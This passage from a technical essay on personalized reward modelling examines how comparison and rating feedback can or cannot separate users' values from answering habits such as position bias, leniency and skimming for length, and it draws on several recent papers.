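Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way of combining the rewards of different types that gives a well-defined ranking. This is because comparisons leave an unknown constant in each type's rewards. Suppose a rule scores each response by the lowest reward any type gives it, then selects the response with the highest score. If type A gives two responses 3 and 1, and type B gives them 0 and 1, the rule selects the second response. Adding 10 to both of type B's rewards changes none of type B's choices, but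 the rule now selects the first response. In a weighted sum, adding a constant to one type's rewards changes every response's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

The recommendation to weight everyone equally is a reasonable default, but the proof assumes that all types turn rewards into choices by the same formula, with the same β. If the βs differ and are unknown, the average is as arbitrary as the rule about the lowest reward, because rescaling one type's rewards can change which response is chosen.

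### Recovering the average without tracking users

Anonymous comparisons don't generally determine users' average reward, even if everyone has the same β. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between responses follow a Gaussian distribution, a single shared reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of P(1 − P), where P is the user's probability of picking a given response. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so users who choose decisively get less weight.

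Their formula implies that a user's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, although they conclude that the most decisive users end up with no influence. It levels off because the weight shrinks only about as fast as the preferences grow. With one feature of variance 1, a user with a preference of strength 4 has about 1.8 times as much influence as a user with a preference of strength 1, and no user can have more than about 1.9 times the influence of the user with strength 1.

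Aouad and colleagues regard this discount as a bias against people who care strongly, because their model assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If decisive users are merely more consistent, the discount partly corrects an advantage they should not have had. Comparisons cannot show whether these users care more or just answer more consistently.

The sign estimator changes the training objective so that it counts only how often the reward ranks the chosen response higher and ignores by how much. It assumes that preferences are symmetric, so that for every user who deviates from the average in one direction, another deviates equally in the other. Suppose response A's reward exceeds response B's by 1 on average, and two such users have gaps of 4 and −2. They pick A with probabilities of 98 and 12 per cent, which average 55 per cent, a majority for A. Under symmetry, the majority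 choice on each pair agrees with the average reward, so fitting the majority's choices recovers the direction of the average.

The sign estimator can fail without symmetry. In one case from the paper's opening example, 70 per cent of users prefer an option by 1 and 30 per cent reject it by 3. The average reward is −0.2, but the option wins 53 per cent of comparisons, so a shared reward favours it, and the sign estimator would too.

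Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people based on survey interviews. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. With a shared reward, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was about 63 degrees, and the two disagreed on 12 per cent of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these figures to about 41 degrees and 8 per cent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violations of it.

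The sign estimator also did better than mixture models that tracked which answers came from the same person. A mixture with two types improved on the shared reward, but mixtures with three and five types did worse than the one with two. Panel data contain more information about individuals, but a model has to estimate more parameters to use it.

The "true average" in this experiment is an average of products, because the researchers derived each simulated person's rewards from the choice probabilities. Someone to whom GPT-4o-mini assigned more extreme probabilities counted as caring more. For Ida and Tomas, the majority choice and the average of their fitted rewards would both favor prose. According to the 2026 ICML conference summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than a shared reward on real human feedback. That accuracy is useful, but it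 can't show whether the people who counted for more cared more or clicked more carefully.

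## Which answering habits can be separated by changing how the question is put?

Ida's comparisons can't reveal how much she cares, because a strong preference expressed inconsistently can produce the same choices as a weaker one expressed more consistently. Other habits are easier to separate from values. We can do so if something about the situation changes the habit's effect without changing the value, and if that thing varies across the same person's comparisons. The order of two responses on the screen usually meets both conditions. It affects the choices of someone who tends to click on the first option, but it doesn't change what either response contains.

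To separate a user's preference for a response from a habit of picking the first option, the order has to vary for that user. Suppose half of a population always sees response A first and the other half always sees it second. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the difference in how often they pick A shows the average bias towards the first option. But a user who always saw A first and picked it 80 per cent of the time may like A or may like the first position, and other people's answers can't show which.

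### Reversing the order

Now suppose this user sees the pair in both orders, and picks A 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. If the user never answers at random, the composite formula adds the position pull c to the log-odds in the first case and subtracts it in the second:

preference + c = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

preference − c = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The preference is half the sum and the pull is half the difference; both are 0.69. Without the pull, the user would pick A 67 per cent of the time. The preference is still a product of β and the difference in reward, so reversing the order removes the pull but doesn't separate the user's consistency, β, from the difference in reward.

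These figures take many answers to estimate. With twenty answers in each order, the pull has a margin of error of about 0.7, so it could still be zero.

A system can identify a user's pull towards the first option without showing any pair twice. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed list of responses linked by comparisons, this is possible if the comparisons contain a suitable loop. If a user sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three preferences cancel around the loop, and the log-odds of picking the first option add up to 3c, where c is the strength of the pull. If a company always puts its new model's answers first and its old model's second, there is no such loop. A pull towards the first option then has the same effect as a preference for the new model, however many answers the user gives.

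A low-rank model needs even fewer comparisons. With ten known shared scores, we have to find only ten weights and one position bias, so eleven different comparisons can be enough if we know the exact choice probabilities. The order of the options must not follow from the differences in their scores, and random ordering makes such a dependence very unlikely once there are more than a few comparisons.

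The split depends on the formula. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) treats position bias as a mixture, in which crowd workers base some answers on quality and others on an irrelevant feature of the task. In a simple version, our user clicks on the first option without reading 30 per cent of the time and otherwise judges on quality. This also produces 80 and 50 per cent, but the preference for A is 0.92 instead of 0.69.

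Easier pairs can show which formula fits better. If the preference were 3, an added pull of 0.69 would make the user pick the better response 98 per cent of the time when it came first and 91 per cent when it came second. The mixture would give 97 and 67 per cent.

The order of the responses can also affect the judgement itself. A short answer may seem like a welcome summary after a long one, but thin when the user reads it first. The effect of order then depends on what the responses contain, and a single c for each user captures only the average effect.

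### What random ordering leaves behind

Randomizing the order of the responses averages out the pull across the whole population, so neither response gains an advantage. But if the model leaves out c, the pull still affects each user's latent.

One reason is chance. Suppose a user doesn't care about length, has a pull of 0.69 toward the first answer, and makes ten comparisons between a long answer and a short one. If the long answer happens to come first seven times, the user picks it 5.7 times on average instead of 5, which looks like a mild taste for length. About a third of users would see either the long or the short answer first at least seven times. This noise shrinks as the user answers more questions.

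Leaving out position also makes the fitted preference too small, even with unlimited data. The user who picks A 80 per cent of the time in one order and 50 per cent in the other picks it 65 per cent of the time overall, which gives log-odds of 0.62, although the actual preference is 0.69. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive a general rule for two responses of nearly equal quality. Leaving out position multiplies the fitted preference by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often the user picks the first and the second of two equally good responses.

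Our user would pick the first of two equally good responses two-thirds of the time, so D is 1/3 and their fitted preference is about 11 per cent smaller than its true size. Someone who picks the first 90 per cent of the time has a D of 0.8, and their fitted preference is 36 per cent of its true size. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers doesn't prevent this shrinkage, because random ordering already produces the same average.

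In a personalized reward model, a user with a strong answering habit would look inconsistent or indifferent, and would get a less personalized chatbot as a result.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on language models acting as judges. They estimated each judge's pull on one set of questions, then fitted its sensitivity to quality on another set, once with the pull included and once without. For the 15 judges with usable ratios, the shrinkage closely matched 1 − D². Including position raised the fitted sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout, for example, from 0.36 to 0.67. It also improved predictions on all four datasets, lowering the average log loss by 14 to 23 per cent. This is strong evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but some of these judges have extreme habits. One picked the first response in more than 99 per cent of judgements on pairs it saw in both orders.

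People seem to have weaker position biases than AI judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 per cent, whereas earlier work had found biases of 25 to 75 per cent in AI judges. Even the 5.1 per cent may partly reflect stronger models having written more of the second responses. If every annotator had a D of 0.05, preferences would shrink by less than 1 per cent. But a small average can also result from large individual biases in opposite directions, which a personalized model would need to account for.

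### Leniency

A thumbs-up depends on how a response's reward compares with the user's own threshold, t, but t cancels out when the user compares two responses. Lena and Karl each have a β of 1 and pick response a over response b 73 per cent of the time, so a's reward is 1 higher than b's for both of them. Lena gives a thumbs-up to response a 95 per cent of the time and to response b 88 per cent of the time, while Karl does so 50 and 27 per cent of the time. In log-odds, a's reward is 3 above Lena's threshold and equal to Karl's. Using both formats on the same responses therefore shows that Lena and Karl agree on how much better a is than b but have different thresholds relative to their rewards.

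A model without a threshold t has to fit generous ratings in some other way. Suppose length, measured in units of 200 words, is the only feature, and a lenient user who doesn't care about length approves 88 per cent of the answers she sees, all of them about 400 words long. The model can fit her ratings only by giving her a weight of 1 on length, so it will produce longer answers for her. Asking her to compare long answers with short ones would expose the mistake, because she would pick each about half the time.

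Comparisons are also more efficient for lenient users, who approve of nearly everything. Estimating the gap between a and b equally precisely from thumbs ratings would take about twelve ratings from Lena for every comparison, and fewer than four from Karl.

Neither format shows why Lena approves so often. She may be more satisfied than Karl with both responses, or she may give a thumbs-up to answers she finds ordinary. The formats can't separate these explanations because adding 3 to all her rewards and to her threshold changes none of her ratings or comparisons. The ambiguity doesn't matter when the system chooses between responses for Lena, but it does matter if a developer takes her thumbs-ups as evidence that the chatbot serves her better than it serves Karl.

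Differences in leniency can be useful for ranking items. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that all users agree on the order of the items, differ only in their thresholds, and rate without noise. Each user's ratings then divide the items into two groups. Strict users distinguish between the best items, while lenient users distinguish between the worst. Because the system doesn't know anyone's threshold, the number of users needed for a near-perfect ranking grows with the square of the number of items. If users compare items instead, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

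A personalized model can't combine different users' ratings into one ranking, because their rankings differ. If Lena approves of all her favourite answers, Karl's stricter ratings don't show which of them she likes best.

### Rankings and ratings in one model

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold. Their method, SCoRa, can then fit both with one generalized Bradley–Terry model. Using synthetic data, they show that collecting both formats on a fixed budget beats collecting either alone in a setting where the order of the best items matters most and the system directs its comparisons towards them.

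SCoRa has one threshold for everyone, so it can't represent leniency. Giving each user a threshold would be a natural extension, but it would not explain why Lena approves so often, because the probability of the data depends only on differences between scores, or between scores and the threshold. The prior, which favours scores and thresholds near zero, sets the zero point.

Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, obtain a stronger identification result by using the same item qualities to explain both ratings and rankings. Each item has a quality p between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). Its ratings follow a binomial distribution with parameter p, and rankings depend on p through a Bradley–Terry formula with a scale parameter θ. If θ = 10 and two items differ in quality by 0.1, people rank the better one higher 73 per cent of the time. The ratings fix the zero point and units of p,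 and the rankings then determine θ. Pearce and Erosheva prove that the model is identifiable, whereas comparisons alone do not determine the zero point or the scale.

This works only if everyone in the same class uses the rating scale the same way. The model allows several classes of judge, each with its own qualities, but has no leniency term for individual judges. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), lenient judges give two grant proposals average ratings of 2 and 3, while strict judges give them 5 and 6. Dividing these averages by 10 gives p, which differs by 0.1 between the proposals in both groups, so with θ = 10 both groups rank the proposals the same way. But because the groups' ratings differ, the model can fit the ratings best by putting lenient and strict judges in separate classes.

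The model is intended for judges with different ideas of quality, so a reader could wrongly assume that classes like these reflect such differences. The combined data at least give some warning, because two classes that differ in their ratings but not in their rankings may well differ only in leniency.

### Agreeing, and using the ends of the scale

Survey researchers have long dealt with response styles, which are lasting differences in how people use rating scales. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of a scale, such as one or five stars.

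The standard way to detect acquiescence works like order reversal. A survey includes statements with opposite meanings, such as "this answer was clear" and "this answer was confusing". Suppose a user agrees with the first 88 per cent of the time and with the second 50 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 2 and 0. Half the difference measures the user's view that the answer was clear, and half the sum measures the tendency to agree; here both are 1. The statements must be true opposites, so "too long" and "too short" would not work, because a user who finds the length right will reject both without having an unusual response style.

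Extreme responding needs a different approach because it can push answers toward either end of the scale. Item response models, which estimate people's traits from their answers to many questions, can include a separate factor for it. One version breaks a five-point answer into steps, in which the person decides whether to choose the midpoint, then which side to take, and finally whether to go to the end of that side. The person's opinion determines the side, while a personal style factor affects the last step on every question.

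Comparing a user's ratings across questions works best when the questions have little to do with each other. A user who gives only one or five stars for humour may care a great deal about humour. If the same user does this for tone, spelling, sources and length, a response style becomes the more plausible explanation, though this assumes that nobody feels strongly about everything.

Anchoring vignettes don't need as wide a range of questions. King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon introduced them in a 2004 paper, *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People rate themselves and several briefly described imaginary people on the same scale. In one application, respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did. But the Chinese respondents also gave the imaginary people higher ratings than the Mexican respondents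 did, and adjusting for this reversed the comparison.

A chatbot developer could ask every user to rate the same two example answers, one mediocre and one good. Suppose two users each give a new response four stars. The first gave the mediocre example four stars and the good one five, while the second gave them two and three. The first user therefore rated the new response the same as the mediocre example, while the second rated it higher than the good one.

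The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale the same way for the examples as for their own case. A user might violate this by rating the examples carefully and then rushing through the ratings of ordinary conversations. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the level of each example the same way, apart from random error. This is much harder to satisfy when people's values differ. If one example is long and detailed, Vera may consider it better than Nora does, and the correction would treat this difference in values as a difference in leniency. Users therefore need to agree on the examples as much as they do on the anchors for consistency.

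### Does stability mark a value?

Response styles are clearly habits, so studies that follow them over time are a good test of whether what stays the same is a value and what changes is noise.

In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles* (2010), Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, with different questions each time. People's response styles had a substantial stable component, and demographic characteristics explained only a small part of it. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (Wetzel, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a German panel, on average, about half of the variation between people in these two styles on a given occasion reflected lasting traits.

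We therefore cannot tell a value from a habit by how stable a person's answers are. Even if a question were repeated a year later, much of the person's response style would remain in the covariance between the two answers.

A user's values can also change while their answering habits stay the same. For example, a user may want long explanations while learning to program and short ones a year later.

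A better test is to change the presentation in ways that shouldn't matter to users and see whether the differences between them remain. If a user's apparent liking for a response disappears when the order or wording is reversed, it was probably a habit. If it remains, it could still be a habit, because one tied to content, such as Hugo's attraction to longer answers, can persist through all of these changes.

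### A reward model with two latents

These methods suggest how to build a personalized reward model with one latent for values, z, and another for habits, q. For a comparison, the model would be:

log-odds of choosing a = r(a, z) − r(b, z) + g(presentation, q)

The reward r depends on a response's text and the user's values, while the function g depends on the user's habits and how the system presented the question. In the simplest case, g is the position term c·s from the composite formula. For thumbs ratings, the model compares r(a, z) with a threshold that depends on q.

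Building it takes a few changes to an ordinary variational model. The developer must first record the order, format and wording of each question. VPL's encoder always receives the chosen response first, and Liu and colleagues warn that relabelling data this way erases information about on-screen position. The modified model's encoder then produces z and q from the user's feedback, and training fits r and g together. When the chatbot uses the reward model, it drops g and scores responses with r alone.

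Keeping values and habits apart depends on the inputs to r and g, not on the names of the latents. If g took the responses as input, it could learn that a user likes long answers and leave r with nothing to explain. If r took screen position as input, it could treat being first as a quality of the response. Separating values from habits also requires the presentation to vary independently of the content for each user.

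Forcing z and q to be statistically independent would be a mistake, because values and habits can be correlated. People in a hurry, for example, may want short answers and also click on the first option. But when a new user has given little feedback and often picks the first option, the encoder may infer from this correlation that they want short answers. That inference might be right for most users and wrong for this one, even though r never takes a response's position as input. As the user answers more questions about length, their own choices should outweigh the inference.

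For ratings, the model also needs a zero point set by convention, or anchors if the developer wants to compare satisfaction across users. Ratings and comparisons must reflect the same underlying reward. If people judge usefulness when they give a thumbs-up but style when they compare responses, the model could misclassify the difference as an answering habit.

DIAL, a method by Cai and colleagues, comes close to this design. It models each AI judge as having its own preferences and its own tendency to favour a response because of its position. The preferences combine one direction shared by all judges with a few on which they differ. In tests on simulated data and three real benchmarks, DIAL remained accurate when the response order was unbalanced. However, the individual judges are language models, and DIAL pools the human judgements, so the tests don't show whether it can separate one person's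 values from that person's habits.

*OSCAR* also includes a term for each judge's position bias, along with terms for response length and for favouring models from the judge's own family. Because all judges share one set of quality scores, the model can capture differences in their sensitivity and bias but not in what they value.

### Bias parameters for human annotators

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) model individual people but also assume a shared reward. Their method adds a parameter to DPO for how much each annotator favours a declared attribute, such as length or Markdown formatting. When an annotator who favours long answers picks the longer one, the choice affects the chatbot's training less, because bias explains part of the choice. Picking the shorter one affects the training more.

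Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases, as long as shared comparisons involving the attribute link all the annotators together. The votes don't determine the average bias, because lowering everyone's bias by 1 and raising the reward for the attribute by 1 leaves every choice probability the same. The developer has to set the average some other way. By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the original model's answers, but the developer can choose a different target. They rightly describe this as a normative decision.

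To test the method on known biases, the researchers added signatures to AI responses, with names that signalled a gender and an ethnicity. They gave each of 60 simulated annotators its own bias towards these signals. The original model, with half a billion parameters, signed with a woman's name 50 per cent of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96 per cent, and BA-DPO to only 54 or 55 per cent. The estimated biases correlated with the assigned ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for ethnicity. EM-DPO, which looks for types of user, put at least 54 of the 60 annotators into one type, although the researchers had created three classes of equal size.

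Estimating each annotator's bias separately made almost no difference to the chatbot. A version of BA-DPO with one bias parameter for everyone produced nearly the same results, because a chatbot that has no information about who is asking can't reflect differences between annotators. The separate estimates were useful for predicting each annotator's votes, and they predicted them as well as the true bias values did.

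Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. The true biases in this dataset are unknown, and a longer answer is sometimes better, so the change in length doesn't show that BA-DPO removed the right amount. They also checked whether the model predicted votes better when two responses differed greatly in length than when they didn't. The difference was about 13 percentage points with DPO and 2 points or less with BA-DPO. This suggests that BA-DPO removed the length preference from the model's reward, but not that the preference was a bias.

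Assuming a shared reward suits a developer who wants to remove a declared bias, but it is wrong for personalization because every lasting difference in how much annotators favour length then counts as a difference in bias. BA-DPO would give Vera and Hugo the same bias parameter and count Vera's real preference for thorough answers as a bias relative to Nora.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also uses latents to remove biases, but its latents describe responses instead of users. The reward model receives only the latents that an encoder extracts, which are meant to be free of bias. The paper checks its identification results on synthetic data and applies the method to two biases in text, one of them sycophancy. Removing length from the latents would stop Hugo's habit from misleading the reward model, but it would also keep the model from representing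 Vera's taste.

### Lowering β for suspect answers

Instead of estimating a habit from a user's answers, a developer can ask a language model which answers look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by giving each label its own β:

β = σ(k(m − D))

D is now the language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The developer tunes the cut-off m and the steepness k on validation data. A label gets a β close to 1 if its D is well below m, and close to 0 if its D is well above m.

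One of the classic problems that inspired the method describes Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. The method gives this choice a low β but keeps β high for someone who answers correctly. Lowering β for the whole question would discard the correct answers along with the biased ones.

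The simulated feedback favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Suppose biased labels get a β of 0.1 and correct ones 0.9. At the start of training, when both answers have the same reward, each biased label has a ninth of the effect of a correct label. Three biased labels together then have a third of the effect of one correct label, so training initially favours the correct answer even though most of the labels are wrong.

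On a large set of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, the trained chatbot gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and less than 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. Its success depended on how well the language model recognized each bias. Compared with fixed-β training, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher for biases the model detected well, but at most 1 point higher for the four it detected little better than chance.

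Despite its name, this β is better understood as the weight the language model gives each piece of evidence than as a measure of a person's consistency. It depends on which response the person chose, so it can't come from an ordinary model of choice, where the probabilities of the two responses must add up to 100 per cent. If the difference in reward is 1, a β of 0.9 gives the better response a probability of 71 per cent and a β of 0.1 gives the worse one 48 per cent, for a total of 119 per cent.

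The method also relies on information from outside the user's feedback. Probability theory gives the question about Linda the same correct answer for every user. To judge a choice between a long answer and a short one, the language model would need information about what the particular user wants. Lowering β whenever someone picks the longer answer would reduce the influence of Hugo's habit, but it would discount Vera's honest choices just as much. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, and defends the method only for situations in which psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally.

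## When can no amount of the same feedback separate a habit from a value?

Reversing the order of two responses can reveal a user's bias towards the first option, because the order doesn't change the responses. But length is part of a response, so it can affect both what a user wants and what draws their attention.

Vera wants long answers and reads them, so for length she has w = 1 and h = 0. A new user, Felix, doesn't mind how long an answer is (w = 0), but he skims and clicks on whichever answer looks fuller (h = 1). Both have β = 1, no position pull and no random answers.

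### Why the answers fix only the sum

Suppose every feature that drives a habit can also carry value, so that one list φ serves for both. The bracket in the composite formula becomes:

w·Δφ + h·Δφ = (w + h)·Δφ

Adding any amount d to a user's w and subtracting it from their h leaves w + h unchanged. The bracket therefore stays the same for every pair of responses, and so does every choice probability. Taking d = −1 turns Vera's w and h into Felix's.

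The proof covers every kind of feedback that depends on the responses only through this sum. When one response is 200 words longer than the other, Vera and Felix each pick the longer one 73 per cent of the time. If shown the same pair again, each makes the same choice 61 per cent of the time. The usual formula for rankings treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest. Under this formula, each ranks responses of 200, 400 and 600 words from longest to shortest 49 per cent of the time. If they have the same threshold for a thumbs-up, they are also equally likely to give one to any response. The probability of a record is a product of terms like these, so Vera and Felix are equally likely to produce any given record, however long it is.

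A model with separate parameters for w and h will still estimate both, but its prior determines the split between them. Suppose the prior treats w and h as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unlimited data from Felix fix w + h at 1, so the model estimates w = 0.5 and h = 0.5. If the developer had given h a variance of 0.25, the estimates would be w = 0.8 and h = 0.2, which fit Felix's answers equally well.

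Adding users doesn't help, because each brings a new w and a new h. Ferrara and colleagues call the same problem "reward-bias degeneracy", but in their model all annotators share a reward, so only one number is left undetermined for the whole population, the average bias. When each user has a personal reward, one number is left undetermined per user for each feature that a habit and a value share.

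We could identify Felix's habit if it depended on a feature he doesn't value. If he were drawn to bullet points out of habit and we knew that he didn't care about them, we could vary bullets and length separately and measure the habit by how much the bullets affected his choices. But we can't learn from his choices that he doesn't care about bullets, so we would have to learn that some other way.

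### When users mean different things by the same word

Users who type comments instead of clicking create a similar problem. Maya says "fine" when an answer suits her, while Jon says it when an answer disappoints him and he doesn't want to explain why. Suppose the log-odds of saying "fine" equal k times the user's reward for the answer, with k = 1 for Maya and k = −1 for Jon. Maya's reward is 1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one, and Jon's is the reverse. Both then say "fine" after 73 per cent of short answers and 27 per cent of long ones, even though Maya prefers short answers and Jon prefers long ones.

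The consistency parameter also multiplies the reward, but it can't be negative, so comparisons leave only the strength of a preference undetermined. In Jon's case, the direction is undetermined too. A language model that interprets "fine" in its most common sense will be wrong about Jon, although it will be right about most users, and more comments from Jon will only make it more confident in its misinterpretation.

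A few comparisons would settle what each person means by "fine". Maya picks the short answer over the long one 88 per cent of the time and Jon picks the long one just as often, so Maya tends to choose the answers she calls "fine" and Jon tends to reject the ones he calls "fine". Once a system has worked out the sign of k, it can also learn from comments made without a choice.

However, this interprets the word only by what drives the choices. If Felix calls long answers "fine" and also clicks on them, his words and clicks agree because both follow w + h. Hugo also skims but would be happier with short answers. If he clicks on long answers and then complains about their length, his clicks and complaints measure different things. We would need a further reason to believe the complaint rather than the click.

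The wording of a question can cause the same problem, as with the two annotators who understood "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using methods from survey research. In differential item functioning analysis, researchers check whether people who answer related questions alike still diverge on one particular question. In cognitive interviews, people explain how they understood the question. Personalization may be appropriate if annotators value different things, but if they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

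### What the general theorems assume

The argument about w + h is a small case of a broader problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Biases and habits belong to the planner. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, that behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Felix, for example, has no reward for length and a planner that produces clicks on the longer answer anyway.

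It seems natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule;
- the person wants exactly what they do, and does it perfectly;
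- the person wants the opposite of what they do, and fails perfectly.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in any explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, because one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. The composite formula may illustrate why. Vera and Felix each need one non-zero number for length, while Hugo needs two (w = −0.5 and h = 1.5). Preferring fewer terms would leave Vera and Felix tied and rule out Hugo, who is at least as believable as either.

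The theorem concerns actions in sequential tasks, but it applies directly to pairwise feedback if we treat each pair as a situation and each click as an action. It is so strong because it allows any planner. The composite formula allows far fewer. For example, if we ignore position, it can't describe someone who usually picks a over b, b over c and c over a. But if habits and values share the same features, any w still fits, because h can make up the difference. The formula can even describe someone who systematically picks what they like least, with h = −2w.

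Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach a much more encouraging result by assuming that the planner is known. They study comparisons between fragments of behaviour and assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a given β. Unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments then identify the reward for every step that can occur. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the rate of mistakes shows the size of each difference in reward.

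This result is about pairwise comparisons, so it applies here directly. But Skalse and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real people are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly. If we applied it to Felix's clicks, we would infer a reward of 1 on length, because the result assumes that every consistent tendency in his choices comes from the reward.

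An experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows how much such a premise can matter. Fifty people first learned the payoffs of a delivery game, expressed in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward. They then gave 1,812 preferences between short clips of a van's movements. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The paper's alternative assumes that people judge by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. The standard model therefore favors a car speeding towards a wall, which hasn't lost anything yet, over a car that escapes the wall with a scrape, while the regret model favors the car that escapes.

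The regret model predicted the participants' choices better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. The researchers also used each model to learn a reward from the same choices, then found the best driving policy for that reward. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with small samples, but both models did well with large ones, so a wrong assumption about how people judge doesn't always lead to a bad policy.

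The two models make identical predictions about two finished answers to the same prompt if the conversation ends there, but they can differ in a longer conversation. Suppose a user picks a response that asks a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer. A model that assumes the user judged only the response itself may learn that the user likes being asked questions. The experiment didn't compare a habit with a value, so it is relevant to habits such as Felix's only by analogy.

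*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) finds a similar distortion in simulations of people's priorities. Some simulated respondents decide lexicographically, meaning they consult a lower priority only when the higher ones are tied. A model that assumes they weigh all their priorities together gives too much weight to the top one.

The theorem about rotated latents in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* concerns a different kind of ambiguity. It assumes that the prior treats the latent's dimensions as independent and that the model receives only the observations. VPL's prior meets the first condition, so the argument carries over to its latents. The paper's experiments used images, so they are relevant only by analogy. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random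 seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without knowing the true factors, they also couldn't tell which models had separated them well.

A rotated latent still contains all the information, so a developer who knew the true values and habits of some users could learn to rotate it back. The same method would not work for merging. Suppose half the users with w + h = 1 are like Vera and half are like Felix. Even if the developer knew the true values and habits of some of them, the best estimate of w for the next such user would be 0.5, which is wrong for both types.

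### Assumptions that separate the two

A developer can still separate habit from value by assuming more about their form. Suppose that Felix's habit depends only on which answer is longer, not how much longer, while the effect of Vera's value grows with the difference. When the gap is 20 words instead of 200, Vera picks the longer answer 52 per cent of the time, while Felix still picks it 73 per cent of the time. Close comparisons would then separate them. The developer can confirm from the data that Felix's choices jump as soon as one answer is longer, but can't tell from the data that the jump is a habit, and so must assume that too.

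Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, because they say what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone.

Even routine data cleaning can involve a normative assumption. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Careless answers may be pulling the ratings down, in which case removing these annotators corrects an error. But people with more permissive views may also happen to be less consistent, and removing them would then exclude their views. The researchers favour treating the inconsistency as a serious measurement problem, but they leave open whether filtering improves a reward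 model.

### Asking the user to read in full

Collecting feedback under different reading conditions is more promising, because it may change the habit directly. Suppose Felix makes some comparisons in his usual way. For others, chosen at random, the system reveals both answers one paragraph at a time and shows the buttons only at the end. His fitted weight on length is 1.0 when he skims and 0.2 when he reads in full, so he picks an answer that is 200 words longer 73 per cent of the time when skimming and 55 per cent when reading in full.

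The change of 0.8 is identified. Because the system assigned the conditions at random, we can attribute it to how Felix read the answers and not to the answers themselves. But measuring it precisely takes many comparisons. If every comparison has a gap of 200 words, the margin of error is about 0.8 with 50 comparisons in each condition and about 0.4 with 200 comparisons in each.

It is tempting to call the remaining 0.2 Felix's value, but several explanations fit the same two figures:

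| Explanation | Skimming | Reading in full |
|---|---|---|
| The habit disappears | w = 0.2, h = 0.8 | w = 0.2, h = 0 |
| Some of the habit remains (Felix) | w = 0, h = 1 | w = 0, h = 0.2 |
| Much of the habit remains (Hugo) | w = −0.5, h = 1.5 | w = −0.5, h = 0.7 |
| The value itself changes | w = 1, h = 0 | w = 0.2, h = 0 |

The last row is plausible. A user might like long answers because they are easy to skim, but like them much less when made to read every word. If that user usually skims, the figure from skimming is the better guide to what to write for them. Values can depend on how people will use an answer, so the test should match that use as closely as possible.

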